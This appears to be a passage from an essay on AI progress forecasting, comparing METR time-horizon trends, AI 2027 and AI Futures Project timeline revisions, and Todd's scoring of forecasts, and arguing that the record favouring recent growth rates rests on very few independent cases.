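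She withdrew her software forecasts on 5 March, seven weeks after making them. By then METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval. She did not take that figure literally and looked at the tasks behind it. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and a browser, which would take a person weeks or months. She thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

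Her March guess of 100 hours by the end of December requires a doubling every 107 days from 12 hours, so it resembles the fast trend extended from the newest and highest reading. METR's figure of about 40 hours in November equals the 80th percentile of her January forecast. If growth has continued at METR's latest pace since September, the leading model will reach nearly 80 hours by the end of December. Her January median would then be much too low and her March guess a little too high.

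### AI 2027 and its curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a time-horizon curve that was faster than exponential. On such a curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $s$, that date is $T/s$ months away. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon grows like this:

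| Each doubling is shorter by | Growth after one year | After two years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8× | 64× | Never |
| 5% | 9× | 124× | 80 months |
| 10% | 10× | 415× | 40 months |
| 15% | 13× | 18,000× | 27 months |

After a year, the first three rows differ by less than the typical error in one time horizon. After two years, the choice of $s$ determines the forecast, and the data available at the time provide almost no basis for choosing it.

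Forecasters who favor such curves argue from the structure of long tasks. Cotra suggests that most projects lasting months are collections of shorter tasks, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work, since planning how to divide the work can take months.

Greenblatt objected that steady exponential growth still fitted the data well and was simpler. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that this curvature would halve his 170-day doubling time before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, gave about 35%. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the doubling time averaged about 116 days, shorter than Greenblatt's forecast but longer than the 85 days that Kokotajlo's case requires. A faster constant rate would explain this average as well as curvature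 would.

#### The authors' revisions

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, partly because of corrections to their model and a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the change as confirmation that the scenario had never had a sound basis, and he concluded that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term.

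Within months the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to TH1.1, added the newest models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

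Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways. It was one of the new models behind the shorter doubling time, and it also impressed him enough to lower the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the 18-month change in his forecast. Both adjustments may be right, but a later correction to Opus 4.6's results would weaken both.

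In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon full automation requires or how sharply the trend will bend. They switched to giving most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their method extrapolates the uplift minus 1, so a company with no benefit from AI scores zero.

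The forecasters took care with the newest data. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so the quantity they were extrapolating had doubled about every two months. But the second survey came around the time of Mythos Preview, which scored above Anthropic's long-run trend. They therefore treated Mythos as if it had arrived on the day the trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

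He estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20, which takes 4.2 doublings. These are the dates that each doubling time implies:

| Doubling time | Basis | Automated coding arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Surveys as reported | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Adjusted for Mythos | Late 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's choice | Mid-2028 |

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, says that the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after METR's November report on Anthropic. He agrees with the direction of the change but, unlike the project, thinks AI that fully automates AI research is less than 50% likely in 2027. He also criticizes people who needed the report to change their minds, asking whether they are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on Anthropic's chart.

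The intermediate predictions in *AI 2027* have held up fairly well, though it is too early to score its final dates. In April its authors assumed that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure at 70 to 90%. These estimates suggest that the scenario was too fast, but not by much. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because agents handle much shorter tasks in real research work than the scenario implied.

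### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

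Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
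| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low. Models passed that score a year early, even on the uncorrected version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's repairs in June 2026 then raised scores, which makes the error look larger than it was.

The biggest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. No trend line covered this event, and Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

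Todd gives two reasons for his early misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured benchmark gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then improved.

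Some forecasts were accurate or too high, although most people underestimated AI in this period. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment. Planned Obsolescence records that Cotra's forecasts for 2025, made in December 2024, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but much too low on revenue.

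### How few cases there are

The table compares the growth rates that forecasters could have used with the rates that followed, all as doubling times in months. In the last three rows, the final column gives the doubling time from the newest model at the time, using its revised horizon, to GPT-6 Astra.

| Forecast | Long-run rate | Recent rate | Rate used | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018, largest training runs | 18 (Moore's law) | 3.4 | 3.4 | More than 24, up to 2020 |
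| METR, March 2025 | 7 | about 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 7 | 3 to 5 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Recent rates gave more accurate forecasts than long-run rates in all three later cases, but together these cases provide little more evidence than one would. They use the same series, cover overlapping months and end with the same model. Todd's scoring adds other measures, but mostly of the same models over the same period. The accuracy of all these forecasts depended on whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would continue.

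Counting the four wins separately makes the record look much stronger than it is. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea how often recent rates beat long-run ones and treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Four wins and one loss would give a 90% interval of 42 to 94% for that frequency. One win and one loss, which is closer to the truth, would give 14 to 86%.

These cases are also not a random sample. People remember the 2018 trend because it was dramatic and then broke, and they remember Cotra's forecast because she retracted it so soon. Forecasts that turn out about right rarely get a second article. The choice of dates also affects the conclusion. Todd's 18 months fall entirely within a period of fast growth, whereas someone who scored forecasts of the largest training runs in 2020 would have concluded that people expect too much. Panels such as LEAP reduce this problem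 by fixing the questions in advance and scoring all of them, but a single panel in a period of fast growth still provides only one case.

Forecasts halfway between the two growth rates were too low by a factor of about two to three in 2025 and 2026, but in 2018 this method would have worked much better than using the recent rate alone. Averaging the growth rates behind the 3.4-month and 18-month doubling times gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. That is between the 4.5 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for all milestone models after 2017 and the 8.7 months they found for the largest. The halfway forecast would still have overestimated GPT-3's compute about 29-fold, compared with about 370-fold for the recent rate alone.

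The two episodes differed in ways that a forecaster could have seen at the time. In 2018, the fastest growth came from a few flagship projects, and continuing it would have required spending hundreds of times more on a single run within three years. The faster growth since 2024 appeared in models from several companies and on more than one measure, and it did not depend on a comparable rise in the cost of a single run. These differences seem a good reason to have trusted the recent rate more in the second case, but this explanation came after both episodes, and nobody has tested it on a third.
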